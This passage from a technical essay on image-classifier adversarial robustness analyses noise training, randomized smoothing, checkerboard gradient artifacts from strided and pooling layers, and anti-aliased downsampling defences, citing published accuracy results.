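A second formula connects noise with attacks directly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* considers an image at a distance d from a flat decision boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. Along any single direction, Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noise therefore causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability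 that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance to the boundary is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary needs a perturbation only about 1/24 as long as this noise, which causes an error 1% of the time.

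Random noise of the attack's length would be useless for fooling the network. If that length is 0.23, the noise's component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.23/√3,072, or about 0.004, so the boundary is 55 standard deviations away. Noise training moves the boundary outwards, but the shortest route to it remains far shorter than a random one, so PGD still did much more damage to the noise-trained Squiggles network than random noise of the same size did.

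Real decision boundaries are not flat, so the same paper tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that had standard training, noise training or, on CIFAR-10 only, adversarial training. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images lay close to the predicted line.

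Individual images can be far from the boundary distance predicted by their error rate in noise. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class reached the boundary at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but an attack that accepted any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

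Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its boundary, but noise training increased noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, with its boundary farther away than a flat boundary would be at the same error rate in noise.

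Another version of the formula makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how closely any region must approach typical noisy points, implies that half of an image's noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The CIFAR-10 network that had largely memorised its noisy training images had an average error rate of 22.5% at σ = 0.15. For an image with that error rate, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.11 of an error. Poor accuracy on new noisy images therefore sets an upper bound on robustness around those images.

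### How much noise does a defence need?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that zero-mean noise is "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples. The average dot product of such noise with any fixed direction is zero, so in many cases the noise has almost no effect, or even lowers the loss. Their experiments on handwritten digits supported this. A network trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4% of attacked images, slightly more than one trained without noise.

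The gradient penalty does not contradict this argument, because it comes from the squared product, which doesn't average to zero. Whether the effect is large enough to matter depends on how far the noise reaches in the attack's direction:

| | Digits, fixed-size noise | Squiggles, 60 by 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise in any one direction | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| L2 size of the attack | 7 | 0.15 |
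| Attack size in standard deviations | 28 | 1.9 |

The digit attack changed each of 784 pixels by 0.25, for an L2 size of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Noise never moved a training image close to that far in the attack's direction. With the Squiggles, noise moved about 3% of the training drawings, or about 2 million of 66 million, at least as far in the attack's direction as the attack itself did. This difference is probably a large part of why noise helped so much more with the Squiggles, though the data and architecture also differed.

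The same arithmetic explains why noise training protects an image only up to a limited distance. At σ = 0.1, moving a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 away from the image means lowering the error rate in noise from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Random samples almost never include the remaining errors, so training has almost nothing to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to picking the hardest examples from the noisy ones. Stronger noise would reach more distant boundaries, but it also hides more of the image.

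Later tests on photographs support a position between the two extremes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that noise training moderately improved robustness to small attacks, and that adversarial training did better. It also describes using Gaussian noise to check other defences. Several published ImageNet defences brought no improvement in this noise because they had only made the gradient useless to an attacker, without removing the errors.

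### Averaging over noise at test time

Noise training is easy to confuse with randomized smoothing, which adds noise when the network makes a prediction. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, describe the method as a majority vote. The network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the most frequent class wins. If there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation β, and the winner has probability s, no L2 perturbation smaller than

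βΦ⁻¹(s)

can change the result of the vote. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.23, the same number as in the flat-boundary example. For a single prediction, that number is an estimate, and a curved boundary may be closer. For the vote it is a guarantee, whatever the shape of the network's own boundary.

In the linear model, averaging w · (x + ξ) over the noise gives w · x, so a vote doesn't move the decision boundary. The weights in the two-pattern example stay at 1 and 1, and the fine pattern keeps its 50% share of the perturbation's energy, whereas noise training reduces that share to 0.8%. In a nonlinear network, a vote can change the perturbations, but it doesn't correct the weights that produced them.

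*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg et al., 2020) tested noise training and smoothing separately on digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Smoothing took a vote over predictions on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. It was ineffective on networks trained without noise, because their accuracy collapsed at much weaker noise levels. Networks trained with noise but making ordinary single predictions were about as robust as the smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels. This comparison is approximate, because each group was attacked with a different version of PGD suited to it. It still suggests that noise training produces much of the robustness credited to smoothing, although only smoothing comes with a guarantee.

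As Gao and colleagues raised the noise level, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. They concluded that smoothing lowers clean accuracy too much before it provides satisfactory robustness.

Pal and Sulam proved that noise training can make a smoothed classifier less accurate on clean images when the regions belonging to one class are far apart, because the noise then only shrinks each region. Noise training can help when the regions are close together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped, but the best amount was not necessarily the amount used in the smoothed classifier's vote.

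### Choosing the direction of the noise

If most of the noise goes into directions that don't matter, one remedy is to shift it toward directions that do. For noise with covariance C, which records its strength in each direction, the penalty in the linear model becomes wᵀCw. In the two-pattern example, ordinary noise has a variance of 0.01 on each pattern. Moving the whole 0.02 to the fine pattern leaves the coarse weight at 1 and lowers the fine one to 0.048. The model then suppresses fine detail more than it does with ordinary noise, without weakening its response to broad shading.

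Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this inside a small convolutional network that sorts grey pictures of clothing. They recorded how an attack changed the activations (the outputs of a layer's units) and computed the covariance of those changes. They then added noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained only the layers after it, on clean images. For comparison, they kept the total variance fixed but either ignored the correlations between units or gave all units equal, independent noise. These are the accuracies under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an L∞ limit of 0.10:

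| Layer with noise | Full covariance | Separate strength per unit | Equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second convolutional layer | 54% | 37% | 26% |

The shape of the noise clearly mattered in the second layer. In the first layer, the correlations in the noise did not help at this attack strength. Preble and colleagues suggest this may be because attacks there target individual units. They did not examine perturbation maps, so we can't tell from this experiment whether shaped noise also removes fine texture.

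Estimating the covariance from the activation changes caused by plain Gaussian pixel noise, instead of an attack, worked well. The resulting network was slightly less accurate against weak AutoPGD attacks (69% compared with 72%) but more accurate against strong ones (33% compared with 25%). The early layers evidently give unshaped pixel noise a useful shape. Against weak and moderate attacks, adding Gaussian noise directly to the images generally protected the network better than adding shaped noise in a later layer, although that test used noise during evaluation as well as training.

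Adversarial training gave 74% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.10, compared with 57% for the shaped noise. Preble and colleagues did not find this surprising, because adversarial training adjusts all of the network's weights to the attack, while their method leaves the early layers unchanged from standard training.

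## Where does the checkerboard come from?

Much of a network's response to a checkerboard comes from the layers that shrink the image, and training on clean images does little to correct it. Backpropagation goes through the same layers in reverse, which can leave neighbouring pixels with gradients of very different sizes.

### Filters that skip positions

At each position, the filter of a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. Take a row of pixels x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a filter with three weights (a, b, c) and a stride of 2:

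z₀ = a·x₀ + b·x₁ + c·x₂

z₁ = a·x₂ + b·x₃ + c·x₄

Pixel x₂ contributes to both outputs, with weight c in the first and weight a in the second, while x₃ contributes to only one, with weight b. If the loss has a gradient of 1 with respect to every output, its gradient is a + c at every even pixel and b at every odd one, except at the ends of the row. If all three weights are 1, the gradients alternate between 2 and 1.

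In two dimensions, the factors for rows and columns multiply. With a 3 by 3 filter of ones and a stride of 2, the four pixels in each 2 by 2 block have gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1. A small L2 perturbation keeps these ratios, so it is four times as strong at one pixel as at its diagonal neighbour. A one-step L∞ attack would hide this pattern, because all four gradients have the same sign. If a + c and b had opposite signs, the same attack would show the alternation at full contrast.

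The 4, 2, 2, 1 pattern is the sum of a constant value of 2.25, row stripes and column stripes of strength 0.75 each, and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard of strength 0.25. In the spectrum, each set of stripes puts nine times as much energy at the middle of an edge as the checkerboard puts in the corner, so checking only the corner misses most of the pattern.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explained the checkerboard for networks that generate images. These networks often enlarge a small picture by deconvolution, in which each point of the small picture adds a weighted square to the larger one. A checkerboard appears where the squares overlap unevenly. Backpropagation through a convolutional layer is also a deconvolution, so it can leave the same pattern in the gradient.

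They also showed that the pattern can pass from a gradient into an image. They trained an image generator by following the gradient of a second network, which learned to tell generated pictures from real ones. When the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated pictures had strong artifacts with a period of two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the artifacts were very mild. Adversarial perturbations also follow a network's gradient, so this experiment is a close parallel.

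### Even counts, uneven weights

When the filter width is a multiple of the stride, every pixel contributes to the same number of outputs. With four weights (a, b, c, d) and a stride of 2, that number is two. The gradient is still a + c at even pixels and b + d at odd ones, so it alternates unless the two sums happen to be equal.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example, a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time over a 16 by 16 image. Each pixel contributes to exactly one output, but in every block of four pixels the gradient is −1 at one pixel and 1 at the other three. Odena and colleagues likewise found that image generators with even overlap often learned filters that caused artifacts, though milder ones.

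There is an exact condition for avoiding the pattern. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, write it as

h = h₀ * h′

where h is the layer's filter, h₀ is a block of equal weights as wide as the stride, h′ is any other filter, and * means convolution. For a stride of 2 in one dimension, h₀ is (1, 1). If h′ is (p, q), the result is (p, p + q, q), so the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two. This is the condition b = a + c, which makes the gradients at even and odd pixels equal.

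Kinoshita and Kiya argue that training is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, so they put a fixed layer with the filter h₀ before each strided layer. Adding these layers removed the checkerboard from the backward pass of a small network and raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 86.2%. They attribute the gain to removing the checkerboard, but the added layers also reduce aliasing by averaging neighbouring values before the stride skips some of them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

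### Max-pooling and stacked layers

Many networks also shrink the picture by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. A small change to any other value in the window has no effect on the output, so backpropagation assigns the whole gradient to the position of the largest value and zero to the rest. In a 2 by 2 window, this puts three quarters of the gradient's energy in the differences between positions within the window. Average-pooling outputs the mean of the window, so each of the four positions gets a quarter of the gradient.

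Max-pooling should produce irregular grain more often than a regular grid, because the position of the largest value changes from window to window. Odena and colleagues saw both a regular checkerboard and a less organised fine pattern in images made by following a network's gradient, and they believed max-pooling caused the less organised one.

Flat areas, such as an empty corner of a Squiggles drawing, may be different because every filter position has the same input, so the pattern of active units can repeat exactly from one position to the next. The values in a pooling window are then equal, and software commonly breaks such ties by choosing the same position every time. This could explain why the Squiggles perturbations had a regular checkerboard while the spectrum for CIFAR-10 photographs suggested irregular grain, but it is only a conjecture.

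Several strided layers in a row produce longer periods. Suppose two layers each have three weights of 1 and a stride of 2. The layer farther from the image passes back the gradients 2, 1, 2, 1, and the layer next to the image turns them into 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels. A third layer would make the period eight. Odena and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators. Deconvolution in the last layer alone gave artifacts with a period of 2, and deconvolution in the last two layers gave periods of 2 and 4. When they replaced every deconvolution with plain enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution, the artifacts disappeared.

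Layers with a stride of 1 can weaken a checkerboard pattern. A filter with three weights of 1 turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into alternating 4s and 5s, and a filter with two weights of 1 turns it into a constant 3. Whether a checkerboard reaches the pixels therefore depends on all the layers between the strided layer and the image.

### Where the fine detail enters the gradient

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how the gradient's spectrum changes along the backward pass. They backpropagated from the prediction of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and took the Fourier spectrum of the gradient at successive layers. They averaged each spectrum over all orientations to get a curve of strength against frequency, then fitted a straight line to it. The line slopes steeply downward when the gradient has little fine detail and flattens as the amount of fine detail increases.

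In the last block of the network, where backpropagation starts, the gradient had no strong high-frequency pattern. Checkerboard-like patterns appeared once the gradient passed back through a downsampling step, and fine detail increased with each further step towards the image. Within a block of layers with the same resolution, the slope hardly changed. The jumps in slope between blocks are harder to interpret because the gradient map also grows at each step, and Muzellec and colleagues caution that slopes from maps of different sizes are not comparable.

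A ResNet-50 with random weights showed a similar trend, so the pattern can arise without training on ImageNet. Odena and colleagues had already found that image generators produce artifacts before any training.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the spectrum after each pooling layer contained less fine detail and the checkerboard faded, though some high-frequency artifacts remained. They name max-pooling as a primary source. However, according to their appendix, they also replaced this network's strided convolutions with average-pooling. The comparison therefore shows that the downsampling steps matter, but not how much of the pattern came from max-pooling.

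Their results for VGG-16 are better evidence that max-pooling contributes to the checkerboard, because this older network shrinks the picture only by pooling. On the backward pass, the fine detail in the gradient rose sharply after each max-pooling layer, and the convolutions that followed smoothed it again. With average-pooling, the gradient had less fine detail after a pooling layer than after a convolution. Reducing the stride of max-pooling to 1 also reduced the fine detail, while strides of 2 and 4 gave about the same amount.

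### Does the fine detail carry information?

Muzellec and colleagues next tested whether the gradient's high frequencies help predict the network's output. To first order, a small change ε to the image changes the output by ε · ∇f(x). They removed more and more of the gradient's high frequencies and compared the predicted output with the actual one. Even after strong filtering, the error stayed close to that of the original gradient. Setting the gradient to zero, shuffling its values or replacing it with random noise gave much larger errors. On a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the errors for zero and shuffled gradients were about ten times those for the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative noise.

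That conclusion depends on which changes to the image one considers. If a change contains little fine detail, removing fine detail from the gradient hardly affects the product ε · ∇f(x). But an L2 attack changes the image along the gradient, so if the removed frequencies hold 30% of the gradient's energy, the filtered gradient underestimates the change's effect by 30%. An attacker can therefore benefit from a high-frequency component that doesn't help explain ordinary variation.

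Filtering the gradient helped explain classifiers' decisions. Muzellec and colleagues developed FORGrad, which removes the gradient's frequencies above a cutoff chosen separately for each network and saliency method. They scored the maps by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance, deleting pixels from the original in the same order, and comparing the class probabilities. On ResNet-50, the score of the plain gradient map rose from 0.18 to 0.28. The score of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, rose from 0.23 to 0.37, while one other method got slightly worse. Smoothness alone did not produce a high score, since randomly placed smooth blobs scored −0.02 and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.04.

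### How noise training can remove a structural pattern

The layers could still be the source of the checkerboard even though noise training, which changes the weights but not the layers, removed it from the Squiggles maps. A stride of 2 makes the gradient uneven only when b differs from a + c, and training can change that difference.

Suppose the sum a + b + c, which determines the response to an even brightening, must stay at 3. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, the noise penalty is proportional to (a + c)² + b². Three weights of 1 give a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. The smallest penalty is 4.5, reached when a + c = b = 1.5, which removes the checkerboard. In this simple case, noise training favours exactly the filters that satisfy Kinoshita and Kiya's condition.

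The calculation covers a single linear layer. A deep network could also weaken the checkerboard by smoothing the gradient in a layer nearer the image, or by relying less on the channels that carry the pattern.

Herdt and colleagues showed that a network can keep nearly all its accuracy with a smoother gradient. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a path that applies an ordinary convolution, shrinks the picture by smooth interpolation, and then applies another ordinary convolution. They trained each path to reproduce the original layer's output. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the differences between neighbouring gradient values, averaged over the layers, fell by 8.2%. A simpler method averages four copies of the backward signal, three of them shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically or both, which cancels any pattern with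 a period of two pixels. This reduced the differences by 13.2%.

### From the gradient to the perturbation

A checkerboard inside the network does not always reach the image. Herdt and colleagues' example saliency maps for ResNet-34 had a strong checkerboard at hidden layers but were smooth at the input. They made these maps with DeepLift, which compares the network's activity on an image and on a blank one, so the plain gradient might look different. Yin and colleagues' average perturbation spectrum on CIFAR-10 was roughly uniform, so it showed no strong checkerboard either. Networks for such small images usually keep the full resolution in their first layers, and these layers could smooth out a pattern from later strided layers.

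Kapoor, Bär and colleagues found clear grids in the perturbations themselves (*From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, 2020). They attacked two networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street photograph and averaged the perturbations' spectra over 2,975 images. For one network, ICNet, the spectrum contained a grid of bright points, which indicates a repeating pattern. The grid was nearly the same for every image and changed little with the attack's type, strength or number of steps.

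The patterns were closely tied to the architecture, which is strong evidence that the repeating part of these perturbations comes from the network. But it may come from steps that classifiers don't have. ICNet processes the image at three resolutions and then enlarges its internal maps to label each pixel, and either kind of resizing could add a grid.

Summing perturbations can make a network's grid easier to see. In the earlier experiment with 1,000 noisy copies and a single ResNet-50, the checkerboard became clearer and its period changed as the noise grew stronger. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that the checkerboard is linked to the artifacts that Odena and colleagues described, but does not test this.

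One possible explanation is that the parts specific to each noisy copy cancel. If those parts are independent, their sum over 1,000 copies grows by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, while a part that all the copies share grows by a factor of 1,000. A grid that is a tenth as strong as the variable part in one map would therefore be about three times as strong as that part in the sum. Stronger noise also hides more of the photograph, so the copies have less image content in common and the grid makes up more of what they share. Cancellation would not explain why the period changed.

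A separate experiment in the same paper averaged perturbations over 270 networks, with ten noisy copies for each. The resulting maps showed recognisable parts of the photographed objects. Twelve people, choosing among 20 classes, labelled 80.7% of the maps correctly on average after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each group, compared with 5% for guessing. If each network leaves its own grid, averaging over many networks should cancel the grids and leave what the networks have in common, as happened here. The comparison with the single network is loose, because this experiment also used much weaker noise than the 0.6 that made the checkerboard most obvious.

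### Narrow filters and fine grain

The small size of the filters causes fine detail too, in addition to strides and pooling, according to *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020). By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. A filter three pixels wide therefore responds to many spacings of stripes, while a filter as wide as the image can respond to a single spacing. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1) ignores stripes that alternate at every pixel but passes half the strength of stripes that repeat every four pixels.

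Narrow filters must respond to a broad range of frequencies, but this example shows that they don't have to prefer high ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues therefore needed experiments as well as this argument to show that training leads to fine detail.

In one of these, they hid a signal for the correct class in the CIFAR-10 images, at low, middle or high frequencies, and trained linear networks on the altered images. A network that picks up the signal can classify the test images, which contain it too, far better than usual. These are the accuracies for networks with three hidden layers:

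| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights everywhere | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Small filters, different weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Filters as wide as the image | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

Without a hidden signal, linear networks of these kinds reached between 35% and 41%. Only the network with small, shared filters made much use of the finer signals. The network with small filters but different weights at each position mostly missed them, so small filters alone were not enough.

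The perturbations followed the same division, and those for networks with small, shared filters had the most high-frequency energy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, the networks' perturbation spectra did not differ. So the architecture makes fine detail easy to learn, but the data must contain some that is useful. This effect depends on what the network learns, unlike the effect of downsampling, which Muzellec and colleagues measured in untrained networks. It also doesn't require a regular period, so it could add to the irregular grain in photographs.

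### Patches in transformers

Ortega Caro and colleagues also compared a ResNet-18 with vision transformers on CIFAR-10, stopping the ResNet's training at about 80% accuracy to match the transformers. Under L∞ PGD, the transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's. The attacks still succeeded almost every time. Transformers with smaller patches had finer perturbations, as one would expect if narrow filters matter.

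The first layer of a vision transformer multiplies every patch by the same weights, so it is a strided convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch size. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

The shared weights can also produce a grid in the same way as the 2 by 2 filter of Herdt and colleagues. Each pixel belongs to one patch, and its gradient depends on the weights for its position in it. If neighbouring patches have similar gradients at the first layer's output, the pattern repeats from patch to patch. For 16 by 16 pixel patches on a 224 by 224 image, the repetition appears in the spectrum at 14 cycles per image and at multiples of 14, so a grid with sharp edges contains both coarse and fine frequencies.

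This account fits the patch-aligned perturbations that Heshmati and colleagues found on ViT-S/16, which uses patches of this size. But the later layers also process the image patch by patch, so the first layer's weights may not be the only cause.

FORGrad improved saliency maps less for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues say this is because transformers have no max-pooling or striding. A standard vision transformer does have one strided step, which divides the image into patches, but a ResNet-50 has several.

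### Bands along the image border

Convolutional networks usually add a border of extra values around the picture so that it keeps its size, which is called padding. Zeros are the most common choice, but a network can also repeat the edge pixel, mirror the image, or continue with pixels from the opposite side. With three weights of 1 and a stride of 1, the gradients from the edge inwards are:

| Padding | Edge pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
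|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Repeated edge pixel | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mirrored image | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Opposite side | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such effects in perturbations against ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks for each type of padding and averaged the absolute pixel changes over the successful attacks. After standard training, L2 perturbations lay mainly in the centre of the image. L∞ perturbations were more evenly spread but had unusual values in or near the outermost pixels. After adversarial training, most of these border effects disappeared for L∞ attacks, but some remained for L2 attacks.

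The simple count does not predict the direction of the effect. With zero padding, the edge pixel has the smaller gradient, but L∞ AutoPGD changed the border more than the neighbouring pixels. AutoPGD uses the gradient's sign, so the border may have changed more because its sign was steadier from step to step. Square, an L∞ attack that uses random search instead of the gradient, changed the border much less than the rest of the image on the same networks. A bright or dark frame around a perturbation map therefore depends on both the padding and the attack, and can appear whatever the photograph shows at its edges.

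## Does a checkerboard mean that the classifier is fragile?

A checkerboard in a perturbation map suggests that the classifier responds to that pattern, but it doesn't show how much the classifier's weakness depends on it. The checkerboard has four possible explanations, which can overlap. It may be a by-product of backpropagation that barely affects the output. It may mark a real weakness, because layers that skip positions let fine patterns appear as coarse ones. It may be part of the fine detail that helps a network predict the class. Or it may exploit interference between features that share the same neurons.

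In the most direct tests of the sampling explanation, researchers rebuilt networks so that fine patterns no longer appeared as coarse ones. Strong attacks still easily fooled these networks unless the networks were also adversarially trained.

### Is it only a by-product of the gradient?

Two earlier findings support this explanation. The checkerboard appears even in untrained networks, and Muzellec and colleagues could predict a network's output about as well after filtering fine detail out of the gradient. But an attack changes the image along the gradient, so it can use the checkerboard whether the pattern comes from training or from the layout of the layers.

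Max-pooling is a partial exception. Suppose a pooling window holds two values, both 0, and the software assigns the whole gradient to the first. According to the gradient, lowering the first value by 0.01 should lower the output by 0.01, but the output stays at 0 because the second value is now larger. Raising the first value by 0.01 does raise the output. A checkerboard that comes from such ties would therefore have only part of the effect predicted from the gradient.

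How much a visible checkerboard matters also depends on the attack norm. An FGSM map shows even a very weak checkerboard at full contrast, so the pattern could be almost irrelevant to the attack. The Squiggles maps come from an L2 attack. A checkerboard that is visible across a whole L2 map probably holds a good part of the perturbation's energy, so it is hard to dismiss as a drawing artefact.

### How a fine pattern passes as a coarse one

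If a layer keeps every other value in the row 1, −1, 1, −1, it outputs 1, 1, or −1, −1 if it starts one position later. These are the same outputs that an even brightening or darkening would produce, so the finest possible pattern has been turned into a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing. The usual remedy is to blur before sampling. The average of each neighbouring pair in the row is 0, so blurring removes the fine pattern before it can be aliased.

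Aliasing is closely tied to the uneven gradients of strided layers. A filter with weights (a, b, c) and a stride of 2 responds to the row 1, −1, 1, −1 with a − b + c at every position. The gradients it passes back to even and odd pixels, a + c and b, differ by the same amount. A single linear layer therefore produces a checkerboard in the gradient exactly when it aliases a checkerboard in the image. Kinoshita and Kiya's condition, b = a + c, removes both. If all three weights are 1, the layer responds to the checkerboard a third as strongly as to a uniform increase in brightness of the same size.

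In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) used this principle to attack a simple system that measures horizontal changes in brightness and then discards every other row and column. The attack sets the pixels that the system keeps to values that produce the desired output, and uses the discarded pixels to hide the change from a viewer. The output looked completely different, although the image looked the same and no pixel changed by more than 16/255.

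A year earlier, Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found evidence against aliasing as the main weakness. They examined the seven points where a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet shrinks its feature maps, and found that about half of the resulting frequencies contained a substantial contribution from a higher frequency. The share was almost the same for photographs the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and PGD attacks raised it only slightly.

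A network can tolerate so much aliasing because each layer has many channels. Suppose one channel copies the left pixel of each pair and another copies the right one. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1 in the first channel and −1, −1 in the second, while a row of ones gives 1, 1 in both. Either channel's output for the alternating row could also come from a constant row, but the two outputs together show that the pixels alternate. In a separate test, Ribeiro and Schön trained a ResNet-20 to identify the frequency of a noisy wave pattern. It was 99.2% accurate even though more than half of its internal frequency components were aliased.

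Their count does not rule out aliasing, however, because it measures how many components contain a false contribution, not whether that contribution pushes the network towards the right or wrong class. An attack could change the aliased content greatly without changing the count.

### Networks built without aliasing

A better test is to change the layers, retrain the network and attack it again. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred the internal maps before every sampling step and around max-pooling. They also changed the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because its sharp cutoff creates new fine detail. Their modified ReLU works on an enlarged map, blurs the result, and shifts each channel so that at least 60% of its values are not set to zero.

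These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps. The L∞ limits are evidently in brightness steps out of 255:

| Training and layers | Clean | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard, anti-aliased | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial, partly anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

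Without adversarial training, the anti-aliased layers helped a lot against weak attacks but little against the strongest. On TinyImageNet, they raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 4.0% to 21.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.6% to 48.5%. With adversarial training, they slightly lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 but helped against L2 attacks, which the training had not included. Under the strongest L2 attack, they raised accuracy from 22.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 47.1% on TinyImageNet.

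Less aliasing may not have caused all of this gain. On the ResNet-50, blurring without the shifted ReLU did much worse than blurring with it, and shifting a ReLU changes more about a network than its sampling. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that their layers do not hide the gradient from an attacker, because every operation is differentiable and the networks train normally. The argument is fair, but they tested only FGSM and PGD, and a more varied set of attacks could find errors that 20 steps of PGD miss.

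In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) changed only the sampling. Their layer, FLC pooling, computes the Fourier transform of an internal map, keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms the result back at half the size. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 contains only a frequency that the layer cuts, so the output is 0, 0. Unlike a blur, this cut removes all aliasing from the sampling step.

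With standard training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD with a small limit of 1/255 from 7.2% to only 10.0%. Grabinski and colleagues call the improvement marginal and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough without adversarial training. Since a similar fix to the sampling gained only about three points here, other changes may account for much of the larger gain in the ResNet-50 experiment.

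In the follow-up, *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) point out that cutting off frequencies sharply leaves ripples around edges in the picture. Their layer, ASAP, fades the frequencies out smoothly before cutting them. They tried it on five architectures with standard training on ImageNet. Under AutoPGD with a limit of 1/255, the best ASAP network classified 1.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.3% for the best ordinary network. The gain was much larger on photographs with simulated defects such as noise or bad weather, where a ResNet-50's accuracy was 50.8% with ASAP and 40.8% without it. Part of that difference could come from training, because the ordinary networks were ready-made.

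### What alias-free layers add to adversarial training

With adversarial training the gains look much larger, but they vary enormously. Both studies trained on FGSM attacks, which are cheap to compute, and then tested the networks with PGD at a limit of 8/255:

| Network and data | Ordinary layers | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preact-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (2022) | 0.2% | 38.4% | not tested |
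| Preact-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (2023) | 32.5% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (2023) | 21.1% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, CIFAR-10 (2023) | 23.4% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Preact-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (2022) | 15.4% | 19.8% | not tested |

The first two rows have the same architecture and photographs, yet FLC pooling gained 38 points in one and less than one point in the other. The difference comes from catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of FGSM training in which the network at some point learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to PGD. The ordinary network failed this way in 2022 but not in 2023, when the training schedule was different. For the two other CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy with ordinary layers varied by about 15 points between training runs, which suggests that some runs failed and others didn't.

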